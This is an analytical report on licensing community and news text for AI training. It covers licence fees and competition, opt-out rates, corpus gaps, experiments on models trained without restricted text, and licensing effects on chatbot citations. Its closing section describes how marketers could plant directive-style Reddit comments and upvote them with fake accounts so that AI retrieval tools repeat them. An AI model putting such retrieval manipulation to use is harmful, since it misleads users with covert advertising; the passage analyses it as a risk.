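A licence costing $60 million a year would take 0.6% of the revenue of a developer that earns $10 billion a year, and 60% of the revenue of one that earns $100 million. If the smaller developer also licensed News Corp's text for $50 million a year, the two licences would cost more than its total revenue. Techdirt's *AI And Copyright* (2025) argues that large companies can use expensive licences to protect their position, because such licences create "prohibitive barriers to entry".

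A platform can, however, charge different buyers different prices. Another copy of the text costs Reddit very little to provide, so it would gain from selling one to a small developer for $500,000 if the alternative was no sale. It might still decline because Google could ask for a lower price too, the negotiations might cost more than the sale brings in, or the small buyer might leak the archive. Stack Overflow has addressed these problems by selling to smaller customers through a marketplace.

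Pay per crawl helps new developers less than its low prices suggest. A start-up training a general model needs about as many pages as Google does. At a tenth of a cent each, a billion pages would cost either company $1 million. The cost grows with a company's size only for retrieval, where more users mean more requests.

### Fees that rise with revenue

With a fee of 0.6% of revenue, a developer earning $10 billion would pay $60 million, while one earning $100 million would pay $600,000. Doug Leeds, a co-founder of the Internet Licensing Collective, told Guaglione that its revenue-based fee therefore "allows for entrants." India's proposal goes further, since a developer would pay nothing until it starts selling its product.

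The rate matters as much as the formula. Mather Economics, which advises publishers, estimated that collective licensing could bring them 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue. The smaller developer would then owe $15 million to $35 million a year. A start-up that spends nearly everything it earns on computing could not pay that, while an established company might cover it from profits elsewhere. Unlike a flat fee, a percentage fee adds to the cost of every sale, so developers may pass some of it on to customers.

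Revenue from AI can also be hard to measure. It is easy to identify if a company sells only a chatbot, but Google earns money from advertisements beside AI summaries and would have to agree with the licensor on how much of that income comes from AI. A narrow definition of AI revenue would favour companies that give their models away to support another business.

### Exclusive deals and access

Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026), in *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use*, warn that powerful technology companies are "locking up data through exclusive agreements". An exclusive deal is worse for a new developer than a high price, because the developer can't buy the text at any price. The largest developers might pay extra for exclusivity just to keep competitors out. Most known deals are non-exclusive, though, so price is currently the more common obstacle.

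A collective or statutory licence could prevent exclusivity by offering everyone the same terms. ASCAP has operated since 1941 under a court settlement that requires it to license anyone who asks, and a judge sets the fee if the two sides cannot agree. Another article in the ProMarket symposium to which Sag contributed argues that keeping the AI market competitive requires "a statutory or collective licensing regime", because only a few companies can now afford good data.

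Giving all developers the same permission to copy community text would not ensure that small ones could get it. A statutory licence lets a developer copy posts without infringing copyright, but it does not require Reddit to supply 17 billion of them. India's proposal covers only works that a developer can lawfully access, and Reddit could still put its pages behind a login and charge for the feed. A small developer could then owe both a royalty and an access fee. To avoid this, the law would also have to require platforms to supply their text on fair terms, which would take away much of their current bargaining power.

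### Research and open-weight models

University researchers usually have no AI revenue to share. *Limitations of current copyright frameworks for large language models* argues that if developers depended entirely on licences, models trained on scientific literature could be limited to a few rich institutions. It adds that researchers seldom earn anything directly from their papers, so a royalty might not reach the people who did the work. Royalties for forum posts might likewise not reach the people who wrote them.

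The EU already lets research organisations mine text for scientific purposes without permission. US law is less certain. In a talk published in *Generative AI Is Terrific, But Is It Really Legal?* (Chayes, Samuelson and Nagaraj, 2026), Samuelson said that nonprofit research is a favoured use but a broad ruling against commercial developers could affect researchers too.

A research exemption can also help companies. Hollich cites a German case about LAION, a nonprofit that collected links to images and their captions for AI training, in which the court allowed such bodies to scrape works for datasets. Stability AI had used LAION's data to train a commercial image generator. Such datasets lower the cost of entry for start-ups that could not build their own, but Google can download them too. An exemption that covered only research organisations' own use would close this route to both start-ups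 and Google.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, create a different problem because the developer may earn nothing from a model that thousands of other companies use. A royalty based on the developer's revenue would then be zero, and a royalty per answer would require reports from users the developer doesn't know. A law could instead charge the companies that sell services based on the model, but legislators would have to decide which of them are large enough to charge. A private licence could forbid releasing the weights. Platforms have some reason to ask for that, because a company that downloads the model benefits from the text without paying for it.

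### Whether free copying helps small developers more

Defenders of licensing reply that free copying has not put small and large developers on equal terms either. The blog Copyhype points out that collecting, cleaning and processing text at the scale needed for training is expensive even without licences. Its example is Anthropic, which hired a former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project to build a collection of professionally edited text that other companies would not have. Start-ups would still lack access to that collection if courts ruled that training is fair use.

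Established developers also gathered much of their text before platforms closed their APIs. A start-up in 2026 has the same legal right to train on Reddit as they do, but faces login tests, blocked crawlers and possible lawsuits over access. It could use old public datasets, but these lack the newest posts. Requiring licences only from now on would increase this disadvantage, because established developers would keep what they took for free. A royalty on current revenue, including revenue from existing models, would treat start-ups and established developers more equally.

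Despite this reply, licences could still do harm. A start-up that can raise money for computers and engineers may still fail if it also needs $60 million for Reddit's text. Free copying would remove that expense, though most of the start-up's other disadvantages would remain. A modest royalty based on revenue, with free use below a certain size, would do almost as much for small developers and still collect money from large ones. But for community text, the royalty would help small developers only if platforms also had to sell them access.

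## Which text is missing from a licensed corpus

A licence requirement would also change which text developers train on. A developer can lose a source because the owner refuses, nobody can find an owner, negotiating costs more than the text is worth, or the price is too high.

Under an opt-out rule like the EU's, a developer may copy from anyone who hasn't objected, so only refusals keep text out of the corpus. When the law requires permission, text is also left out if its owner never answers. Refusals are much easier to measure than the other three causes because sites publish them in robots.txt files.

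### Owners who refuse

In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) examined 14,000 web domains behind the public corpora C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. They chose about 4,000 because those domains supplied the most text, and sampled the other 10,000 at random. They used archived copies to track how each site's robots.txt file and terms of service had changed since 2016. They counted a site's text as restricted if its robots.txt file completely blocked at least one crawler belonging to an AI developer or a web archive.

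Sites that restricted AI crawlers supplied about 1% of the text in the three corpora in mid-2023 and 5% to 7% by April 2024. Among the largest domains, the share rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year, mainly because of news sites, forums and social media. Restrictions varied by developer. Sites with 26% of the text from C4's largest domains restricted OpenAI's crawlers, while sites with 5% restricted those of Cohere, a smaller developer.

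The newest audit is much larger and shows that most ordinary sites still don't opt out of AI training. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, crawled all the Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domains on lists drawn from Common Crawl, and reached 3.4 million sites in October 2026. The share that had opted out ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Sites among the world's million most popular opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as other sites in the same country.

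The true rates are probably higher, because a list drawn from Common Crawl misses many sites that block its crawler. Lawenda also randomly sampled 10,000 domains from the Slovak registry. Of those that responded, 4.3% opted out, compared with 2.9% on the Slovak list.

Shoptet, a company that hosts online shops, made the choice for many owners. In August or September 2026, it added a refusal of AI training to its customers' robots.txt files unless they changed a setting. That default produced 78% of the Czech opt-outs and 70% of the Slovak ones. Where owners had to switch on an opt-out themselves, at most 2.1% did. Most of the text on these sites is product descriptions, but a company that hosts thousands of forums could withdraw them all in the same way. This would matter more in Czech or Slovak than in English, because developers have less other text in those languages.

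Small forums have a reason to stay open to crawlers, because a site that blocks AI training may also disappear from search. According to *terms.txt* (2026), more than a third of the crawler requests that Cloudflare could classify come from bots that serve several purposes. The community text most likely to be withheld is therefore on large, professionally run platforms, and on sites such as Archive of Our Own whose writers object to AI.

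### Which news sites refuse

Refusals could also lower the average reliability of what remains. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. It checked their robots.txt files for rules about 63 AI crawlers. Among sites that had such a file in 2025, 60.0% of the reputable ones disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. In September 2023, the figures were 23% and 4.6%.

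The gap between reputable and misinformation sites is different when measured by how many reject a crawler's requests outright. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested pages under the name of Anthropic's ClaudeBot, 24.8% of the reputable sites and 25.6% of the misinformation sites rejected the requests. Under another name associated with Anthropic, the figures were 18.0% and 10.2%. Misinformation is therefore harder to collect than it appears from robots.txt files alone.

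Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, found a similar pattern in robots.txt files and looked for its effects in FineWeb, a large English corpus drawn from Common Crawl. News outlets rated highly for accuracy supplied 0.46% of the text in FineWeb's first release from 2020 and 0.26% in a 2025 release. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not claim that blocking caused the fall. But the share of FineWeb that a model rated as educational rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since.

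Companies that want publicity mostly leave their sites open to AI training crawlers. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 18 of 569 start-ups funded by the investment firm Y Combinator, or 3.2%, had rules blocking a training crawler. Mehri and colleagues run a company that measures how visible businesses are in AI answers, so they have a commercial interest in the subject. If other companies behave the same way, a corpus that respects refusals could include a boiler manufacturer's product page but omit the forum thread in which engineers complain about the boiler.

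### Owners nobody can find

Closed forums, old mailing lists and sites where people post anonymously are the community text most at risk of being left out of a licensed corpus, because developers may be unable to find the people whose permission they need. Suppose a heating forum closed in 2015. Common Crawl may still have its threads, but a developer would know the engineers who wrote them only by their usernames and might be unable to trace the site's owner.

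Developers disagree about how to apply an opt-out rule to sites that have posted no notice. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) describes a strict approach. Lucie's developers removed web pages from two large datasets if the site had no robots.txt file in July 2024 or had one that blocked Common Crawl. This excluded sites that had shut down as well as working sites whose owners never wrote a file.

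The developers of Apertus, an open Swiss model, remove only the text of sites that have objected. According to *Apertus* (2025), this removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the text in other languages. The losses outside English were mostly in widely used European languages. Opt-outs may therefore remove relatively little text in minority languages, although Shoptet's default shows that one company can quickly change that.

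*Apertus 1.5* (2026), which describes a later version of Apertus that also processes images, compares two rules for filtering MINT-1T, a dataset of images and text. Removing sites that had objected would discard about 2% of the dataset, while keeping only sites that appeared in the developers' database of robots.txt files would discard about 96%. Nearly all of the difference came from sites missing from the database, not from sites that had refused.

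Requiring advance permission would remove even more. In *AI needs better data than the law allows*, Shcherbakov, Dalaud and Peukert (2025) found that fewer than 0.01% of the images in LAION-5B, a public dataset of about five billion, clearly had a licence for unrestricted use, which would leave fewer than 500,000. In an earlier presentation of the research, they compared images that had permissive licences or identifiable owners with the whole dataset. Keeping only the licensed images made the dataset much smaller and severely biased it, while an opt-out rule distorted it less.

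The result for text would be less extreme, because every public Stack Overflow post and Wikipedia article has an open licence. But a cautious developer might still leave them out. The Apertus developers excluded share-alike material from the images and audio they added, and applying the same rule to text would remove both sites.

### Negotiations that cost more than the text

Even a willing owner with a known address may not be worth contacting. For example, a corpus might draw on ten forums. Two large forums each supply 30% of the text, and eight small ones supply the remaining 40%, in shares of 8%, 7%, 6%, 5%, 5%, 4%, 3% and 2%.

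Suppose each 1% of this corpus is worth $10,000 to the developer, the forums do not overlap, and the developer cannot copy text without a licence. A negotiation costs the two sides $55,000 in total, mostly for lawyers, regardless of the forum's size. A deal makes sense only if the forum's text is worth more than $55,000 to the developer. The licence fee does not affect this, because it moves money from one side to the other.

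Each large forum is worth $300,000 and gets a licence easily. The three biggest of the small forums are worth $80,000, $70,000 and $60,000, so they also get one. The other five are worth $50,000 or less and are left out. The corpus shrinks by 19%, and the small forums' share of it falls from 40% to 26%.

| Cost of each negotiation | Small forums that remain | Their share of the licensed corpus |
|---|---|---|
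| No licence needed | 8 | 40% |
| $25,000 | 7 | 39% |
| $55,000 | 3 | 26% |
| $85,000 | 0 | 0% |

Nobody in this example has refused, and nobody has asked for too much money. If the forums overlapped, the loss could be greater.

Suppose the smallest forum is the only one in Welsh. Its text is worth $20,000 at the ordinary rate, but each negotiation costs $55,000, so the developer would need to value each Welsh post 2.75 times as much as an English one. It might, because it has few other sources of informal Welsh. But if few of its customers use the language, it may not think the improvement is worth paying for, however much it would help Welsh speakers.

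A joint deal could keep the small forums' text in the corpus. If one host negotiated for all eight, a single negotiation would cover text worth $400,000, and their share would return to 40%. The Stack Exchange network already works this way for its smaller sites. Posted prices and collective licences could also reduce the cost per forum, if developers accept them.

Real corpora contain far more than ten sources. C4 has text from 15.9 million domains, according to Longpre and colleagues. Even at $100 per domain, negotiations would cost a developer about $1.6 billion before it paid for any text.

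### Prices that only some developers can pay

High prices tend to remove the largest sources. Suppose each large forum in the example asks for $200,000. The developer accepts, because each forum's text is worth $300,000 to it before the $55,000 cost of negotiating. A smaller developer might value the same text at only a third as much, or $100,000 per large forum, so it declines. The best small forum is worth only about $27,000 to it, less than the cost of negotiating, so it ends up with no licensed text.

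Reddit posts and the newest Stack Overflow answers are the community text most likely to be missing for this reason, but only from some developers' corpora. News sites already show this pattern. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the *Wall Street Journal*, *The Times*, *Bild* and several others allowed OpenAI's crawlers while blocking other AI companies' crawlers, which they attribute to licensing agreements. This doesn't prove the other companies found the price too high, since some may never have made an offer.

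Authors Alliance's interview with the legal scholar Amanda Levendowski, *amanda levendowski on fair use for fairer ai* (2018), discusses how copyright favours companies that can buy training data or collect it as a by-product of another business, as Facebook does with its users' messages and photos. Expensive licences would therefore leave small developers more dependent on whatever they can use for free.

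### Levendowski's argument about safe but biased text

*How Copyright Law Can Fix Artificial Intelligence's Implicit Bias Problem* (Levendowski, 2018) argues that free and legally safe text can be a poor sample of how people write. AI systems need large amounts of data, and copyright makes much of it risky to use. Developers therefore choose "easily accessible, legally low-risk works" (Levendowski, quoted in Vice), even when those works are clearly biased.

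One example is the archive of emails from Enron, a Texas energy company that collapsed after a fraud. Researchers used it widely because it was easy to obtain, although few people would consider the emails of Enron's staff typical of ordinary correspondence. Some researchers had used them to study gender bias. Levendowski proposes fair use as a remedy, which would let developers train on a wider range of work without permission. *Fair Learning*, a later law article, similarly argues that broad access to training data would make AI systems "better, safer, and fairer".

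The argument fits community text fairly well. A developer limited to openly licensed text could keep Wikipedia if it accepted the share-alike terms, but would lose most forums. Its corpus would have a neutral article about boilers but few examples of the way worried people describe a leak.

However, the largest developers have not behaved as Levendowski predicted. Anthropic and Meta downloaded millions of pirated books instead of limiting themselves to legally safe ones. Copyright risk has had more influence on cautious projects such as Lucie and Apertus. It would affect all developers only if courts required permission and copyright owners could enforce that requirement.

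Unlicensed corpora are also skewed. Longpre and colleagues compared the largest domains in C4 with a sample of ChatGPT conversations. News sites supplied nearly 40% of the text from those domains, but fewer than 1% of the conversations were about news. In more than 30% of the conversations, users asked for creative writing, which was rare in those domains. The sample came from a technical website and may not represent most users, but the comparison shows that copying the open web does not produce a corpus that matches what people want from a chatbot.

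Developers then skew the text further by choosing what to keep. *AboutMe* (2024) tested the automatic filters that developers use to select high-quality English web pages. When one filter kept only the highest-scoring pages, sites about writing and books rose from 1.8% to 4.2% of the total. When it removed only the lowest-scoring pages, cleaning and other service businesses were among those that lost the most. Such a filter might also remove a heating engineer's website, for reasons unrelated to copyright.

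A wider choice of text would not necessarily remove bias. In *bias mitigation using the copyright doctrine of fair use* (2017), Fast Forward Labs found Levendowski's legal analysis persuasive but thought the benefits were overstated. It saw no reason to expect recent textbooks to be less biased than Wikipedia. This is a reasonable objection to the idea that fair use would eliminate bias, but it does not show that removing small forums and minority languages would be harmless.

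Licensing can also add text that scrapers never reached, such as the answers in Chegg's homework library. A developer could buy the full archive of a forum that had always required a login, or a backup from the former administrator of a closed forum, if the agreements with users allowed the sale. But each deal has to be worth the cost of negotiating it, so licensing is more likely to add a large, well-organised collection than the five small forums that dropped out of the example.

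## How licensing changes what models know and say

Removing a forum from a training corpus changes a model only if the model would have learned something from the forum that it can't learn from other text. A licence can also change a chatbot's answers without affecting its training, by letting it retrieve pages it otherwise couldn't. Someone with a leaking boiler might therefore get worse advice because the model never trained on heating forums, or different advice because the developer licensed one forum and not another.

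### Training without sites that opted out

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, trained two models that differed only in their training text. Both were very small by current standards, with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and both processed 100 billion tokens. One trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages chosen for their educational value. The other trained on the same collection minus the 8% of text that came from sites whose robots.txt files blocked AI crawlers in January 2025.

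On ten standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on everything averaged 42.5% and the one trained without opted-out text averaged 42.8%. That lead comes from a single test about what pronouns refer to. Without that test, the second model would trail by 0.3 points. Both gaps are small enough to be chance. Also removing the sites of 1,158 news publishers cut the text by a further 4% and left the average at 42.6%. Fan and colleagues think other sites had republished or repeated much of the news.

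The model trained without opted-out data did lose some specific knowledge. It was worse at recalling facts from tables and lists, and at rejecting claims altered to mislead it. On questions about *New York Times* articles, it scored 27.5%, compared with 28.9% for the model trained with that data.

If a forum opts out, its replies may disappear from the corpus more completely than a news story would. When Fan and colleagues searched the remaining corpus for passages from the *New York Times*, many of the matches were republished articles. The matches with Stack Exchange were mostly references to other websites, not copies of the questions and answers.

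The experiment provides little evidence about conversation, because both models trained on pages chosen for educational value. Some of the tests were also too hard to reveal a loss. On one common-sense test with five options per question, both models scored about 20%, the score expected from guessing. No published experiment appears to have removed only forum or question-and-answer text.

### Training only on openly licensed text

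*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) applied a much stricter rule, keeping only text in the public domain or under an open licence. Its eight-terabyte collection draws on 30 sources and includes a lot of community text, such as Stack Exchange, Wikipedia, discussions of open-source code on GitHub and two decades of public chat logs from users of the Ubuntu operating system, but no Reddit text.

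Kandpal and colleagues first trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on equal amounts of text from different corpora. The model trained on their own collection did best on tests of scientific and academic knowledge. On tests of everyday common sense, such as choosing a sensible way to do a practical task, it did significantly worse than models trained on ordinary web text. The researchers suggest that their collection lacks relevant text, and cite research linking one of these tests to personal blogs, tutorials, hobbies and sports.

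This is the closest available evidence of what a model might lose without forums like Reddit, where people explain how to bleed a radiator or remove a stain. But the collection also lacks most blogs and commercial advice pages, so the result does not show how much forums contribute.

Kandpal and colleagues then trained two larger models, called Comma, with 7 billion parameters each. They trained the first on a trillion tokens, and it beat models of the same size and training budget on more than half the tests. It was especially good at programming, and again lagged on everyday tasks. For the second, they doubled the training to two trillion tokens by repeating text, with some sources used as many as 16 times. Repetition brings diminishing returns, and developers now usually train on much more text than this, so a developer limited to open licences could run short of every kind of text.

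A smaller successor relies even more on community text. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) describes a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained in its final stage on text that was 70% from Wikimedia's sites. The model did better than other open models of similar size but worse than the larger Comma models.

### Small languages and specialist subjects

Restricted text made a bigger difference in Norwegian, which has much less text online than English. At the request of Norway's government, de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, trained 7-billion-parameter models with and without publishers' books and newspapers. Adding all this material raised the average score across 28 tasks by 6.7%. They also took the model trained without this material and trained it further on one kind of text at a time.

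| Text used for the extra training | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Non-fiction books and newspapers | +6.5% |
| Newspapers | +6.4% |
| Books first written in Norwegian, and newspapers | +5.5% |
| Non-fiction books | +3.2% |
| Fiction | −1.4% |

The original model got no extra training, so some of each gain may come simply from training longer. Comparing the rows with each other is more informative, and factual writing does better in that comparison. Fiction lowered the average but made the model's own writing more varied.

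The advantage almost disappeared when de la Rosa and colleagues started from Mistral 7B, a model already trained mainly on English. Mistral's undisclosed training data may have been so large that more text added little, or it may have already included similar material. A forum in a small language could therefore be worth much more to a developer training a model from scratch than to one adapting an existing model.

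Restricting training data also seems to put specialist knowledge at risk. Fan and colleagues took a model trained without opted-out sites and added the medical ones back for the last stage of training. After 1.7 trillion tokens in total, it scored 63.0% on questions about biomedical research, compared with 61.4% for a model trained without those sites throughout. With much less training, the same addition produced no consistent gain. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026), a model fine-tuned only on permissively licensed articles was 1.2 percentage points less accurate than one fine-tuned on all the articles. But the restriction also cut the number of articles from 2,657 to 1,431, which alone could explain the loss.

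Knowledge of obscure facts may depend more on restricted sites than general knowledge does. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a test of little-known facts, removed every question whose source pages belonged to a site that restricts AI use. This eliminated 809 of 2,664 questions, or 30%, although such sites supplied only 8% of FineWeb-Edu. The two samples are not directly comparable, but a fact that appears on only a few websites is easier to lose than one that appears on many.

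### Whether larger models would lose more

The leading developers' models are far larger than any of these and train on much more text. This could make a missing source less important, because a fact has more chances to appear elsewhere in the corpus. But larger models also retain more rare details, so they can lose more when a source is missing. On the questions about *New York Times* articles, the smallest of four Qwen2.5 models, with half a billion parameters, scored 24.4%, and one with 7 billion scored 36.4%.

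Fan and colleagues leave open whether their results apply to larger models. The finding about general knowledge seems most likely to hold for them, since many websites repeat that kind of information. The small losses in specialist knowledge are weaker evidence of how larger models would perform, because models with 1.5 billion parameters may be too small to have learned much from the missing text.

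### Repairing gaps with later training

Developers can make up for some missing text after the main training. In instruction tuning, they give the model example requests with good replies, often written by experts, and adjust it to produce similar replies. When De la Rosa and colleagues tuned models on nearly 5,000 examples from research assistants, the gap between the models trained with and without publishers' text narrowed.

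This can replace the form of forum text more easily than its content. A few thousand expert-written conversations might teach a model to ask which boiler someone owns before giving advice, but they could not cover every boiler's common faults. To cover those, the developer could license a specialist archive and use it late in training, as in the medical experiment, or have the chatbot retrieve the relevant page.

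Synthetic text, which models generate, costs less than expert writing. *MixtureVitae* (2025), a mostly openly licensed corpus, includes synthetic text because open sources contain little reasoning or conversation. Models trained on it outperformed those trained on other permissively licensed corpora, and their lead grew with model size.

Kandpal and colleagues excluded such synthetic text from their collection because it is unclear whether anyone can openly license the output of a model trained on unlicensed work. Synthetic text could also weaken Reddit's bargaining position. If a model trained on Reddit writes a million practice conversations, a second developer can train on them and pick up some of Reddit's conversational style without paying Reddit. Those conversations would not contain next month's posts, so synthetic text is a better substitute for Reddit's archive than for its new posts.

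### Whether chatbots favour publishers with deals

The effect of a licence on retrieval is hard to isolate because developers tend to sign contracts with prominent publishers, which chatbots might cite often anyway. The most striking evidence concerns Axel Springer, the German owner of *Bild* and *Welt*. Its agreement with OpenAI lets ChatGPT summarise and link to its articles, including paywalled ones.

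Researchers in Hamburg collected more than 24,000 ChatGPT answers to news questions over five weeks. The websites of *Welt* and *Bild* supplied about 13% of the references in ChatGPT's web version but only 2% through its API, according to The Decoder. *Welt* was the most cited source in the web version and ranked 61st through the API. The quality of its journalism cannot explain the difference, since the articles were the same. Popularity might explain part of it, because the web version favoured well-known outlets in general. The abstract of the study, *ChatGPT as a news recommender system*, reports that licensed outlets appeared more often in the web version but does not claim that the licences caused this.

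A comparison of chatbots also suggests that licensing affects which sources they cite. Fink & Fuchs' *The New Gatekeepers* reports that when the German think tank Agora asked five AI systems for the latest news, ChatGPT cited *Welt* more often than the other nine outlets in its top ten combined. The other four systems each cited a public broadcaster most. If *Welt* were simply the most popular or useful source, the others should have cited it most too. ChatGPT's access to *Welt*'s paid articles is a plausible reason for the difference, though the systems may also search the web in different ways.

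But Axel Springer may be unusual. OtterlyAI and PressRanger, two companies that sell services to publicists, analysed citations from June 2026 and found that pages from OpenAI's partners received 48% more ChatGPT citations than pages from publishers without a deal. The companies present this as a reward for licensing, but most of the advantage probably comes from the partners' prominence, because the same partners also received 46% more citations across all seven AI services in the study.

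British results fit that explanation. The Institute for Public Policy Research, a think tank, asked four AI tools 100 news questions and reported the results in *Revealed*. The *Guardian*, which has a contract with OpenAI, appeared in 58% of ChatGPT's answers and 53% of Google Gemini's. The BBC, which has tried to block AI companies, appeared in none of either tool's answers. Refusing access may therefore affect citations more than signing a contract does.

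*What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) finds that most of the variation in citations arises when a system retrieves pages, before it writes the answer. A licence can affect citations at that stage by making more pages available, even if the developer never tells the model to favour its partners.

Readers may not notice a shift towards licensed outlets. In *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, Yang (2025) analysed more than 366,000 citations from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity models. News citations were concentrated on a few outlets, and the outlets' quality and political leaning did not significantly affect which answers people preferred. A developer could therefore rely more on its licensing partners without losing many users.

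A licensing contract does not guarantee that a model will credit sources accurately. The Decoder's *ChatGPT search provides inaccurate sources even for OpenAI partner publishers* describes a 2024 test by Columbia University's Tow Center in which ChatGPT gave wrong or partly wrong sources for 153 of 200 news quotations, including some from OpenAI's publishing partners.

### Reddit's changing share of citations

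Reddit's prominence in AI answers has causes besides its licences. Google changed its search ranking to favour forums, and Reddit's readership rose from 132 million in August 2023 to 346 million in April 2024, according to CJR. That growth began before Google signed its contract with Reddit in February 2024. BrightEdge's *Reddit's Breakout Year in Search Visibility*, published by a search marketing company, attributes about 88% of Reddit's AI citations to Google's AI Overviews and the rest to ChatGPT.

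Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations fell by 86% in August 2026, according to measurements by the tracking company Promptwatch. Zimmer's *Reddit citations in ChatGPT collapse* reports that the share averaged 3.8% from 18 July to 7 August and 0.52% from 14 to 17 August. Promptwatch could not rule out a fault in its data collection, and OpenAI had not confirmed any change.

A second company, Brandlight, found a similar fall, from 1.94% to 0.21%, which makes a fault at Promptwatch less likely. Brandlight saw no comparable change in Google's AI Overviews or AI Mode. Reddit's contract with OpenAI was probably still in force, so a licence evidently does not guarantee a steady share of citations. If OpenAI had been paying per citation, its payments to Reddit would have fallen by almost 90% within days.

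Researchers who count citations through an API may get misleading results. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), a study of product recommendations, Gemini's API showed many more social and community sources than its consumer app did.

### Whose views and mistakes a large forum passes on

Critics worry that a model that relies heavily on one forum will adopt its users' outlook. There is some support for their premise that people who write online are not a cross-section of the public. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) cites research showing that younger men write a disproportionate share of the web text in training corpora. That research covers the whole web, so it does not show whether adding Reddit makes the imbalance worse.

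It is harder to establish whether the views of a forum's users affect a model's opinions. Researchers would need to train otherwise identical models with and without Reddit's text and ask both the same opinion poll questions. They would also need to repeat the questions after instruction tuning, because developers use that stage to change how models discuss politics and other contested subjects. Tuning might preserve a skew from the corpus, remove it, or replace it with the preferences of the people who wrote the tuning examples.

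Researchers have measured selection more directly in retrieval. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) asked Reddit Answers, Reddit's AI search tool, 10,000 questions based on real posts in 20 advice and support communities, repeating each question three times. They compared the comments the tool quoted with others in the same threads.

Reddit Answers strongly favoured already prominent comments and direct replies to the original post. It was also more likely to pick formal writing that told people what to do than accounts of personal experience. Its summaries then dropped much of the remaining first-person language. Someone who asks what it is like to live with a diagnosis might therefore get a list of instructions, even if the threads were full of people describing their lives.

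This skew comes partly from the tool, so a more representative group of Reddit users would not remove it. The skew may also differ between chatbots. On these advice questions, only 0.4% of the citations from two of OpenAI's GPT models pointed to Reddit, so Reddit users' views had little direct influence on those answers through retrieval.

AI systems can also repeat jokes and mistakes from forums. Google's AI Overviews once gave a pizza recipe that included glue, which CJR traces to a Reddit joke. The example shows that a single post can end up in an AI answer, but not how often this happens or whether forums cause more errors than other websites.

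### Posts written for chatbots to repeat

A marketer who wants a chatbot to recommend a boiler has little to gain from trying to influence its training, where one post is a tiny part of trillions of words. Influencing retrieval is much easier, because the chatbot may base its answer on only a few pages. One planted comment in the right thread could affect what it recommends.

Promptwatch, which sells tools for tracking brands in AI answers, already advises companies that "Reddit marketing should be a core part of your AI visibility strategy". Such marketing need not be deceptive, since a manufacturer can answer questions under its own name, but CJR reported that brands also fill some threads with AI-generated posts. After Reddit's share of ChatGPT citations fell, a public relations executive told Axios that brands needed to be active on many channels (*Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations*,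 2026), so marketers may follow the citations to other sites.

The way Reddit Answers chooses comments could make it easier for marketers to get planted comments into its answers. The tool favours upvoted comments and a formal, directive style, among other features. A marketer can write in that style and upvote the comment from fake accounts. Goyal and colleagues did not test planted comments, and Reddit's moderators and spam filters may remove many of them before the tool can select them.

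*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) examined the pages that four AI search systems cited in answers about politics, health and the environment, and classified about 16% of them as AI-written. This figure does not show how much marketing reaches AI answers, because AI-written pages can be honest and accurate, and people also write deceptive ones. Researchers could measure marketing's reach more directly by checking how often chatbots repeated claims from posts that moderators had identified as covert advertising, before and after the posts were removed.
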